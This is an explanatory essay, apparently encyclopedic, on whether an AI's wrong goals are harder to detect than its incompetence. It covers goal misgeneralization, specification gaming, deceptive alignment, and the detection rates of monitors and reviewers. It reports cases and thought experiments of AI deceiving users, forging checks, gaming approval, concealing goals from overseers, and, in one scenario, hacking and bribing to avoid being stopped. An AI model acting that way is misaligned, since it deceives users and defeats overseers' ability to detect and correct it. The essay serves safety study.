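# Whether an AI's wrong goals are harder to detect than its incompetence

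## Two ways an AI system can fail in a new situation

Modern AI systems learn from examples and feedback, and they sometimes behave badly in conditions that their training did not include. AI safety researchers divide these failures into two kinds. In a **capability failure**, the system lacks the skill it needs, so it gets stuck, makes errors or acts at random. In a **goal failure**, the system keeps its skill but uses it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. A common claim is that incompetence is easy to notice, while a wrong goal pursued competently can look like success. This claim is hard to test, partly because researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds of failure.

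### How training leaves the goal open

Most of the clear examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, often a simple video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what it does. A training algorithm adjusts the program so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. This produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation the program may observe. Developers of language models use a related method: people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn high ratings more likely. In both cases the developers choose the feedback but do not write a goal into the system, and the algorithm selects for outputs without checking any goal behind them.

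*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with a thought experiment. An agent, meaning a program that acts in an environment, learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors therefore earns exactly as much as one that heads for red things, and even a complete record of their training would show no difference between them. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the first agent would head for the doors and the second for the red objects.

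The intended goal here is reaching doors. Reaching red things is a **proxy goal**, an unintended goal that led to good results in training because it went along with the intended one. Any intended goal may have a great many proxies. Hubinger and colleagues inferred that most learned goal-pursuing systems that perform well will have a wrong goal when the training environment cannot separate the intended goal from its proxies. The number of proxies alone does not establish that, because training algorithms favour some goals over others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect the favoured goal to be a proxy fairly often, since a proxy may depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or may give the learner something to aim at more often.

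Sometimes the training record contains enough information to show which goal is being rewarded, but training does not use it. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, the reward depends on a lamp that always turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so an algorithm that selects on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

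The difference shows only under distribution shift, when a system meets situations unlike those in its training. Many shifts are harmless in this respect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the troublesome kind precisely. We can call a situation *separating* if pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy goal lead to different behaviour in it. The probability of a separating situation is α in training and β after deployment, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. When α is close to 0, training almost never penalizes the proxy; in the red-door mazes, α is exactly 0. If β is also close to 1, the deployed system meets separating situations nearly all the time.

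### One agent, both failures

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. During training, a partner program called the "expert" visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The agent could observe its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the problem. This is a goal failure, because the agent still navigated as well as before but followed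 its partner instead of finding the right order.

In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right-hand end.

Both agents received correct feedback throughout. One was rewarded for visiting the spheres in the right order, and the other for reaching the coin. **Goal misgeneralization** is a goal failure that appears under distribution shift even though the training feedback was correct. The name dates from 2022, but Hubinger and colleagues had already described a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They were writing about mesa-optimizers, which are learned programs that themselves search through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. The 2022 work dropped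 the requirement that the system perform such a search, since a system can skilfully pursue the wrong goal with or without one.

One of the co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik, devoted a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019), to the distinction. The note starts from the ordinary notion of robustness as a single number for how well a system keeps working outside its training conditions. A system that has broken and one that is efficiently doing something else can have equally low scores, so Mikulik proposed two axes, capabilities and alignment. Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always good, because robust skill combined with a wrong goal may be worse than total confusion. The note also borrows two terms from the researcher Paul Christiano, calling a failure *benign* when the system does not know how to handle something new and performs poorly, and *malign* when it keeps acting competently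 toward an unintended goal. Both terms describe what the system does, not how easily anyone can detect the failure. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues supplied a formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and yet acts in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes. On the *agent* explanation, the policy pursues some reward function R, and the probability of the path is an average over all candidate reward functions, each weighted by its prior probability η:

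p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Under the *device* explanation, the policy is a fixed rule that optimizes nothing, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding average over such rules. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid maze, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. A policy that walked to where the goal had been in training had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started from a different square, the probability was 0.0674. A policy that found the goal wherever it lay also scored 0.9999, so the comparison of agent and device can detect a lack of skill but can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one. Detecting a wrong goal depends on the other half of the definition, low reward, which requires someone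 who can score the intended goal correctly in the new environment. The researchers also concede that the calculation becomes unmanageable outside toy settings.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would cover any learning system, including language models. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it can do the task well there after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it can be viewed as performing that task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal demands, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

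The added condition matters in borderline cases. Suppose a game-playing agent runs expertly to the end of each level because it cannot recognize a coin anywhere else. It is goal-directed and earns little reward, so it satisfies Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would classify it by whether brief tuning would get it to find the coin. If not, the agent lacks a skill that the intended goal requires, and they would call this a capability failure even if it runs purposefully. Their definition keeps the two categories from overlapping, but applying it requires an experiment, because watching the agent is not enough to classify it.

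Some readers have doubted that the two kinds of failure can be cleanly separated. In the comments under Mikulik's note, one asked for an example of a capability failure that could not equally well count as a failure of the objective. Another suggested robots that have a hand-written reward function and plan by search, but do badly in new settings because the search is too hard for them. The same commenter granted that there is no principled way to infer an imperfect planner's skill and preferences separately from its behaviour alone, but argued that people tell the two apart all the time using other information. That seems right, but it makes the diagnosis depend on what else the observer knows.

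In a later Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. *Misalignment* covers harm that the system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include an instinctive bias left by training. A *mistake* is harm caused without such knowledge, as when an AI that runs a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They set mistakes aside, partly because they consider ordinary safety practices such as testing effective against them. This comes close to assuming that incompetence is the kind of failure that tests catch.

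Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use statistics instead. They gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The paper interprets bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance as incoherence. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. If that holds generally, failures on long tasks will more often look like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias can also come from ignorance. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception about chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time.

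### When the feedback itself was wrong

A system can also acquire a wrong goal because its feedback rewarded the wrong thing. This is **specification gaming**, in which the system does what scores well instead of what its designers wanted. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a current form in which fine-tuning language-model agents may reward the appearance of correctness instead of finished work. Shah, Varma and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals. The two problems are often called *outer* and *inner* misalignment, after a distinction Hubinger and colleagues introduced.

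Langosco and colleagues note that a system gaming its specification scores highly on the reward its designers wrote, whereas a misgeneralizing system scores poorly on it. Anyone who keeps computing the training reward after deployment will therefore see misgeneralization as a drop in the score, while specification gaming will look like good performance.

A system can end up with a wrong goal because its designers stated the goal imperfectly, because what it learned generalizes badly, or, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, for both reasons at once. It can be hard to tell which cause produced a given failure. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. This could be misgeneralization, but OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first,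 so they might have approved of the advice. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to Shah, Varma and colleagues' paper, proposes asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the feedback was sound and the model misgeneralized. Otherwise, the model gamed its specification. The DeepMind researchers put this question to InstructGPT developers, who guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another, so the case remains undecided.

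### More damage is not less visibility

In the texts that established the distinction between capability and goal failures, the main reason given for caring about it was that goal failures can do more damage. Mikulik called goal failures more dangerous because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. Langosco and colleagues argued that an agent with a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent risks only accidents. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the coloured spheres, an agent that did nothing or acted at random usually ended with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert ended far below zero.

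None of these arguments is about whether anyone notices the failure. Hubinger and colleagues do discuss visibility, but only for a narrower case they call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to avoid being modified. The harm then becomes visible from outside only when the system stops behaving well. Such deliberate concealment requires much more than a wrong goal, because the system must also model its own training and expect the threat of modification to end. The agent that followed the anti-expert did not conceal anything. The published pictures show its running total above its head, so anyone who looked at the score could also see the worse of its two failures. The claim that goal failures are harder to see is separate from the claim that they do more harm, and it needs its own argument and evidence.

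## What it means to detect a failure

Whether a failure is detectable depends on what someone has to find out, who is looking, what evidence they have and when they get it. People who disagree about whether wrong goals are hard to detect may just be making different assumptions about these conditions.

After researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level. Anyone who knows that the agent was supposed to get the coin can see that something is wrong. It is harder to establish that the cause is a wrong goal and not an inability to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. It is harder still to identify the goal, because an agent whose goal is to move right would make the same run as one whose goal is to touch the end wall. The common claim is mainly about noticing failures, so "detecting" a failure will mean noticing that something is wrong unless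 the text says otherwise.

### Who is looking, at what, and when

A language model's most common observers are its users, but they give developers little information about its failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This was partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. The unremarked failures included what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", a confident wrong answer that the user accepts, and the "silent mismatch", a plausible response to something other than what the user wanted. A silent mismatch looks like a goal failure, but a model that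 merely misread the request could also produce one.

How visible a failure is can depend as much on the environment as on the failure, because automatic checks can reveal errors that an observer misses. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares agents that write software with agents that operate ordinary computer programs. The software agents overlooked their own errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message revealed what they had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since their environment gave them much less feedback.

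Developers also use monitoring programs, usually a second language model that reads the first one's work, but these can also make mistakes. The automated judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), for example, took an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

Any of these observers may see only the outcome, or may also see the steps that led to it. The steps can reveal failures that the outcome does not. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes runs that passed their final check although the agent had done irreversible damage on the way or had forged the check itself. A third kind of evidence is the model's internal computation. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which examine this computation, might help developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They add that a deceptive model might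 learn to fool those methods as well.

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer falls somewhere between behaviour and internal state. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested how much this reasoning helps automated graders estimate how often models will misbehave after release. For misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant.

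The value of detecting a failure depends on when it is detected. A developer who finds a failure before release can retrain the system, and an operator who finds it before it does harm can stop the run. Someone who finds it after the harm can only prevent a repeat. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incident reports from one working agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other automatic checks prevented none of the new silent failures (those without an error message or breakdown), but kept 87% of them from recurring. People reading the system's output detected these failures best, but only after the failures had happened.

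### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose that a reviewer examines n cases of a system's behaviour. A case can reveal a failure only if the failure changes what the system does in it. The share of reviewed cases in which this happens is the **exposure rate**, p. The reviewer must then flag the changed behaviour as wrong, and the chance of that is the **recognition rate**, r. A single case therefore reveals the failure with probability p × r and leaves it hidden with probability 1 − p × r. If the cases are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them leave it hidden is

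P(miss) = (1 − p × r)^n

Software engineers make a similar separation. In the RIPR model of testing, a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, the corruption reaches the final state, and the tester observes the corrupted part. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits Li and Offutt with adding the last condition to an older version of the model. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that the condition matters because a test can pass even when most of the final state is wrong, if it checks only a part that happens to be right. In the formula above, p covers the first three conditions and r covers the last.

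The following numbers are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Exposure rate p | Recognition rate r | Chance of missing the failure in 50 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 38% | 157 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 61% | 299 |
| 0.002 | 0.95 | 91% | 1,576 |
| 0 | any | 100% | no number is enough |

Even a very good reviewer has a 38% chance of missing a failure that affects one case in fifty. When p × r is small, a 95% chance of detecting the failure requires roughly 3 divided by p × r cases, so halving either rate doubles the number needed. Choosing different cases can raise p, while a better reviewer or better evidence can raise r.

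Real exposure rates can be much lower than the invented ones. Williams and colleagues simulated the release of a new model by taking real ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and letting the new model write the next reply. One misbehaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. After the release of GPT-5.4, graders flagged it in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, someone using the same graders would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of at least one flag. The rate counts only what the graders flagged, so it estimates p × r (plus any false alarms) rather than p. A low count can therefore mean either that the failure is rare or that the graders seldom recognize it.

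Williams and colleagues also wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. They calculated that with about 700,000 replies, they could detect any new kind that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. This assumes that their audit finds every kind that appears ten times or more. For much rarer failures, even recognising every failure in the sample would not be enough. Their example is a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A flawless review of 1 million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing it.

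A reviewer can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare failure without seeing one. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this mismatch in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would give a bad answer, even if it usually gives a good one. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works only for behaviour that someone has already specified and can recognize.

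### When more cases do not help

The formula assumes that each case gives the reviewer an independent chance to recognize the failure, but a reviewer with a blind spot will miss it every time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all reviewers always recognize a certain failure and half never do. The average recognition rate is 0.5, so with p = 0.02 the formula gives a 5% chance of missing the failure after 299 cases. If a single reviewer examines all 299, the real chance is about 50%, because half of reviewers would never recognize it.

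*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a developer may stop testing. The rule bounds the probability that the next case will contain a kind of failure not seen before. It is meant to work with a cheap automated labeller, but a labeller that systematically overlooks some kind of failure would make the system look safer than it is. The rule therefore requires that every true failure have at least some minimum chance of being checked against the correct label. In a test on records of coding agents, bringing the probability of a new kind of failure below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions with perfect labels. With the cheap labeller and random spot checks, it took 8,943 sessions, although only 896 of them needed a careful label.

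The two rates can also affect each other. People who search for something rare tend to miss more of it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students gave worse results, because they were all leaning the same way. Reviewers of AI systems are also looking for rare events, though the effect may not carry over from blood cells to AI transcripts. If it does, a low exposure rate means that reviewers see fewer changed cases and also recognize a smaller share of those they see.

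### Three ways to go unseen

A failure can escape review because the system behaves as intended in every case that anyone checks. For a system that consistently pursues a proxy goal, the exposure rate p is the share of reviewed cases in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In Hubinger and colleagues' red-door mazes, for example, p is 0 for the agent that heads for red things. The rate will be α if reviewers use situations like those in training, and β if they sample from real use after release. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that when training cannot distinguish two goals, a method with no preference among agents that do equally well in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

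Incompetence can go undetected in the same way. An agent that heads for doors but cannot recognize a blue one would also pass every red-door maze. Because every door in those mazes is red, they reveal neither its missing skill nor the red-seeking agent's wrong goal. A low exposure rate depends on which cases the reviewers chose, and it can hide either kind of failure.

In other cases the behaviour does differ from what the designers intended, but it looks sensible to the reviewer. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer supplying the labels. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer labels all the training examples correctly, the two policies give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, and there the engineer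 would agree with the wrong answer. Exposure has occurred, but the recognition rate r is close to 0 for this reviewer. It would be much higher for someone who ran the code and saw it crash.

Finally, a system may hide the failure on purpose, as in deceptive alignment. The exposure rate is again 0 while the system behaves well, but a wider variety of test cases may not raise it because the system is responding to the review. Such a system would need to tell tests from real use, and many tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. This shows that models have an opportunity to hide failures, but not that any model used it. Concealment can also lower r, as when an agent forges a passing result to cover up work it failed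 to do, though the failure it hides in that case may well be incompetence.

The claim that wrong goals are harder to detect than incompetence is strongest when it is about recognising a failure that has already changed the AI's behaviour. Untested inputs can hide a missing skill as well as a wrong goal, and an AI needs more than a wrong goal to conceal a failure. Researchers can test whether reviewers given the same evidence about each case flag competent pursuit of a wrong goal less often than a lack of skill.

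### False alarms

A reviewer who flags every case has a recognition rate, r, of 1 because they never miss a failure that changes the behaviour, but their flags don't distinguish failures from acceptable cases. Any measure of detection therefore also needs the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable cases that the reviewer flags.

Monitors that miss less misbehaviour tend to raise more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, half misbehaviour and half benign, and found a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. The researchers also trained a small model on examples of answers distorted by misleading cues. The trained model missed little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign cases.

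When failures are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most flags false. If the reviewer in the earlier invented example (p = 0.02, r = 0.95) wrongly flags 10% of acceptable cases, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer will correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 98, so only about one flag in six points to a real failure. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a real detector that did worse, despite scoring well on a standard measure. Given one attacked run and one clean run at random, it ranks the attacked run as more suspicious about 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

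A reviewer who becomes suspicious of all competent-looking work will catch more wrong goals but will also reject more good work. To find out whether goal failures are harder to recognize than capability failures, researchers therefore have to compare recognition rates at the same false alarm rate.

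## The argument that a competent wrong goal is harder to notice

The argument for the common claim has four premises:

1. A lack of skill shows as breakdown, nonsense or missed targets.
2. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal looks orderly and purposeful.
3. Reviewers take order and purpose as signs of success.
4. The wrong goal survived training because it agreed with the intended goal wherever anyone checked.

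Premises 1 to 3 are about the recognition rate, r, and together they imply that a reviewer who sees the changed behaviour will usually flag incompetence and usually let a wrong goal pass. Premise 4 is about the exposure rate, p. If the wrong goal and the intended goal produce the same behaviour in every case that people check, even a perfect reviewer has nothing to flag.

Each premise has a weak point. An unskilled system can produce fluent work whose errors the reviewer cannot find (premise 1). Orderly behaviour can look clearly strange to anyone who knows the task (premise 2). A careful reviewer compares the result with the intended goal and ignores how purposeful the work looks (premise 3). Developers can vary the training situations until the two goals lead to different behaviour (premise 4).

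Premise 2 is almost true by definition, because a failure counts as a goal failure only if the system is competent. Shah and colleagues counted a case as goal misgeneralization only if the system visibly kept its skills and did almost perfectly at some non-trivial task. But an agent can do almost perfectly at a task that is obviously not the one its designers set. Whether its competence misleads anyone depends on how the reviewer judges success, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3.

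Something like premise 4 can also hold for a missing skill, but there is still some reason to expect a difference. A half-learned skill tends to produce occasional errors even in familiar situations, while a proxy goal can produce the same behaviour as the intended goal in all of them. Suppose one coding system botches 5% of ordinary tasks, another pursues a proxy goal that changes its behaviour in one task in 2,000, and a reviewer recognizes 90% of the cases of either kind. After 100 tasks from each system, the reviewer has a 1% chance of having missed the incompetence and a 96% chance of having missed the wrong goal. These numbers are invented, and a skill gap that mattered in only one task in 2,000 would be just as hard to find.

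Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. But they note that this remedy is hard to apply in general, because developers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before release. Some features of the world, such as the absence of a major war, stay fixed throughout training, and a learned goal may depend on any of them.

### Fixing only the problems that people see

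Developers fix many of the failures they find, which changes the mix of failures that remain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) starts from the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. The method stops working if people cannot see what goes wrong, and Wentworth argues that using it carelessly can make problems harder to see.

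The main example is a software executive who worries about errors in the company's product. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers remove the messages, so the software fails silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the customers' experience stays the same at first and then probably gets worse as undetected problems pile up.

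Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human ratings works the same way. Some problems disappear because raters see them and mark them down. But raters systematically overlook other problems, and training will favour behaviour whose problems they miss. This can happen even if the system isn't very capable and doesn't intend to hide anything. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for an AI developer to fail is to see early signs of trouble, train them away without addressing their cause, and end up with the same trouble in a less noticeable form.

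An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a system has 100 faults, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. In each round of review, reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each obvious fault and a 40% chance of catching each subtle one, and the developers properly repair every fault caught. After three rounds, about 11 faults remain on average, nearly all of them subtle. The system is much better than before, but the typical remaining fault is half as likely to be caught as an obvious one.

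The result is the same whether the subtle faults are wrong goals or missing skills. The silent errors in the executive's company, for example, are ordinary bugs. Selection therefore cannot show that wrong goals are harder to notice. But if they are already somewhat harder to notice, each round of repairs makes them a larger share of the remaining faults. Training on approval might also give a system the new wrong goal of winning approval, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

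Several commenters objected that how well iteration works is a matter of degree. One argued that training on human ratings partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and that what matters is whether the net improvement is large enough. Another pointed out that researchers can often restate a problem to get useful feedback on it sooner. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways forward, but still thought iteration would almost certainly fail for AI with human-level general ability. The essay's examples do not justify that much confidence, but they do support the narrower point that repeated repairs leave behind problems that are harder to see, even when the repairs remove most of the problems.

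A different objection was that organizations that hide their problems for too long lose customers, members or elections. At the software company, only someone who relies on the dashboard would miss the faults, since customers still experience them and can leave. Selection hides a failure from the people whose judgement drives the repairs, but someone with other evidence may still notice it.

Reviewers sometimes miss a problem because nobody asks the question that would reveal it. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for a home garage. The generator works as advertised, and its owner shares the plans online without ever asking whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered truthfully if asked. It did not lack skill, and it is hard to say that it pursued a wrong goal, but the reviewer had almost no chance of noticing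 the problem. Reviewers without expertise have a similar difficulty. Wentworth notes that people who know little about software engineering cannot tell good engineers from bad ones. They have to judge mostly by appearances, which makes premise 3 more plausible for them than for experts.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a society-wide version of the problem. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning lets people try a vast number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to advance measurable goals much faster than the harder-to-measure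 ones that people actually care about.

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. A government wants to prevent crime, but it measures complaints and how secure people say they feel. At first, the easiest way to improve those figures may be to prevent crime. Under enough pressure to improve them further, the system may hide its failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense of security.

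In this example, incompetence is easier to notice than a wrong goal. A system that is bad at lowering complaints leaves them high, so anyone who reads the figures can see that it has failed. But a system that skilfully suppresses complaints may produce better figures than one that honestly prevents crime. Because suppressing complaints improves the figures, they can mislead even a reviewer who is not impressed by order or purpose.

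This difference lasts only as long as the reviewer relies on that measurement. A survey that asked residents whether anyone had robbed them would reveal the suppressed crimes, unless the system learned to influence the survey too. Christiano expects people to recognize such problems and improve their measures until the systems become too complex for human reasoning. There might then be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. This is a forecast, but it explains how a failure could go unnoticed even if no reviewer were careless.

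### A scheduler and a coding assistant

Two of Shah and colleagues' thought experiments show how much the difficulty of noticing a wrong goal depends on the situation. In one, before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life. She likes to meet her friends in restaurants, so the system could learn either to book meetings where she prefers them or simply to book restaurants. While she prefers restaurants, both goals lead to the same choices, so nobody can tell from the bookings which one the system learned. After the pandemic begins, Alice asks it to arrange a meeting with a friend, and it offers a table at a restaurant. She immediately tells it to arrange a video call instead.

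The exposure rate was zero before the pandemic and jumped when Alice's preferences changed. Her recognition rate was close to 1 from the first wrong booking. The system's polite and efficient manner did not mislead her, because she knew what she wanted and could see what it had offered. Premise 3 fails for a reviewer in that position. She probably would not have noticed incompetence any sooner either, because a scheduler with no information about the pandemic would have offered the same table and she would have given the same answer.

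Later in the dialogue, the system reminds Alice how much she has missed the restaurant's curry. When she says that she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID, and she agrees to go. Shah and colleagues stipulate that the system knows she prefers a video call, so it has not misunderstood her. Alice noticed the failure but then stopped regarding it as one. An incompetent scheduler might have repeated its offer, but it could hardly have persuaded her so well. Skill can therefore lower the recognition rate even after someone has noticed a failure, a possibility that the four premises leave out.

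In the other thought experiment, a company trains a model to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Human programmers compare pairs of them, and training favours the ones they prefer. The programmers then merge those that are good enough. The model ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button instead of useful code. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get those clicks, so the model does it, and people give it larger and larger projects.

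During this period, the model has a wrong goal but has not yet produced a goal failure, because it is doing what the company wants. A programmer who approves its code is right about the code, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the model has a good goal. People tend to reason from results in this way. *Behind Human Error* (Woods and colleagues, 1994), a survey of research on accidents in complex systems, reports that knowing an outcome biases people's judgement of the process that led to it.

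The two goals can also lead to different behavior in small ways, long before anything dramatic happens. If a programmer would merge a flawed change without seeing the flaw, a model that pursues merges has no reason to fix it. If the flaw later causes a crash, it will look like an ordinary bug, and someone who notices it might still mistake the model's wrong goal for a lack of skill.

Shah and colleagues end the story with a scenario they consider quite implausible as written. The model learns from the internet that it is a neural network under human supervision. It hacks into other computers, steals billions of dollars, bribes people to merge its pull requests regardless of what they contain, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. By then the failure is obvious, but the people who notice it can no longer do much about it.

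### Where concealment begins

Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case using two very knowledgeable and intelligent systems, A1 and A2. A1 performs its task as its designers intended. A2 pursues a different goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically throughout training, so feedback on their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

Before the pandemic, the scheduler that pursued restaurant bookings also behaved exactly like a correct one, but it was hiding nothing, because it would have booked the same restaurants whether or not anyone was watching. A2 behaves well because it expects people to react if it does not. Concealment begins when good behaviour depends on what the system expects people to do if they see the alternative. The coding model conceals its plan when it holds it back until it is confident that its overseers will not notice. The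 scheduler's lie about vaccination is a borderline case, because it overcomes Alice's objection but does not hide the booking.

None of the four premises requires concealment, and the possibility of concealment should not count as support for them. Christiano describes how selection could favour systems like A2. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. Training changes a system gradually, so the system may learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to use that strategy.

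### Slips and mistakes in human error research

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between human errors, and some have studied how people detect each kind. The best-known scheme comes from James Reason's *Human Error* (1990). As *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarizes it, *slips* and *lapses* are failures to carry out or remember a workable plan, while *mistakes* are failures in choosing the objective or the means of reaching it.

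*Reducing number entry errors* illustrates the difference with someone filling in a spreadsheet of expenses. Hitting the wrong key is a slip. Carefully entering the figures from the wrong receipts is a mistake. Entering false figures to claim more money is a *violation*, which a computer is unlikely to detect unless the figures form an unusual pattern. A well-executed mistake resembles an AI's goal failure, and a violation resembles concealment.

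The standard view in this field seems to support the argument about AI. Johnson, in teaching slides on types of error, describes slips as "more readily observed" and mistakes as more complex and less understood. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, in *Prospective issues for error detection*, consider intention central to detecting errors, which probably explains the difference. Someone who hits the wrong key can catch the error by comparing the number on the screen with the one they meant to type, but if they are working from the wrong receipts, those numbers will match.

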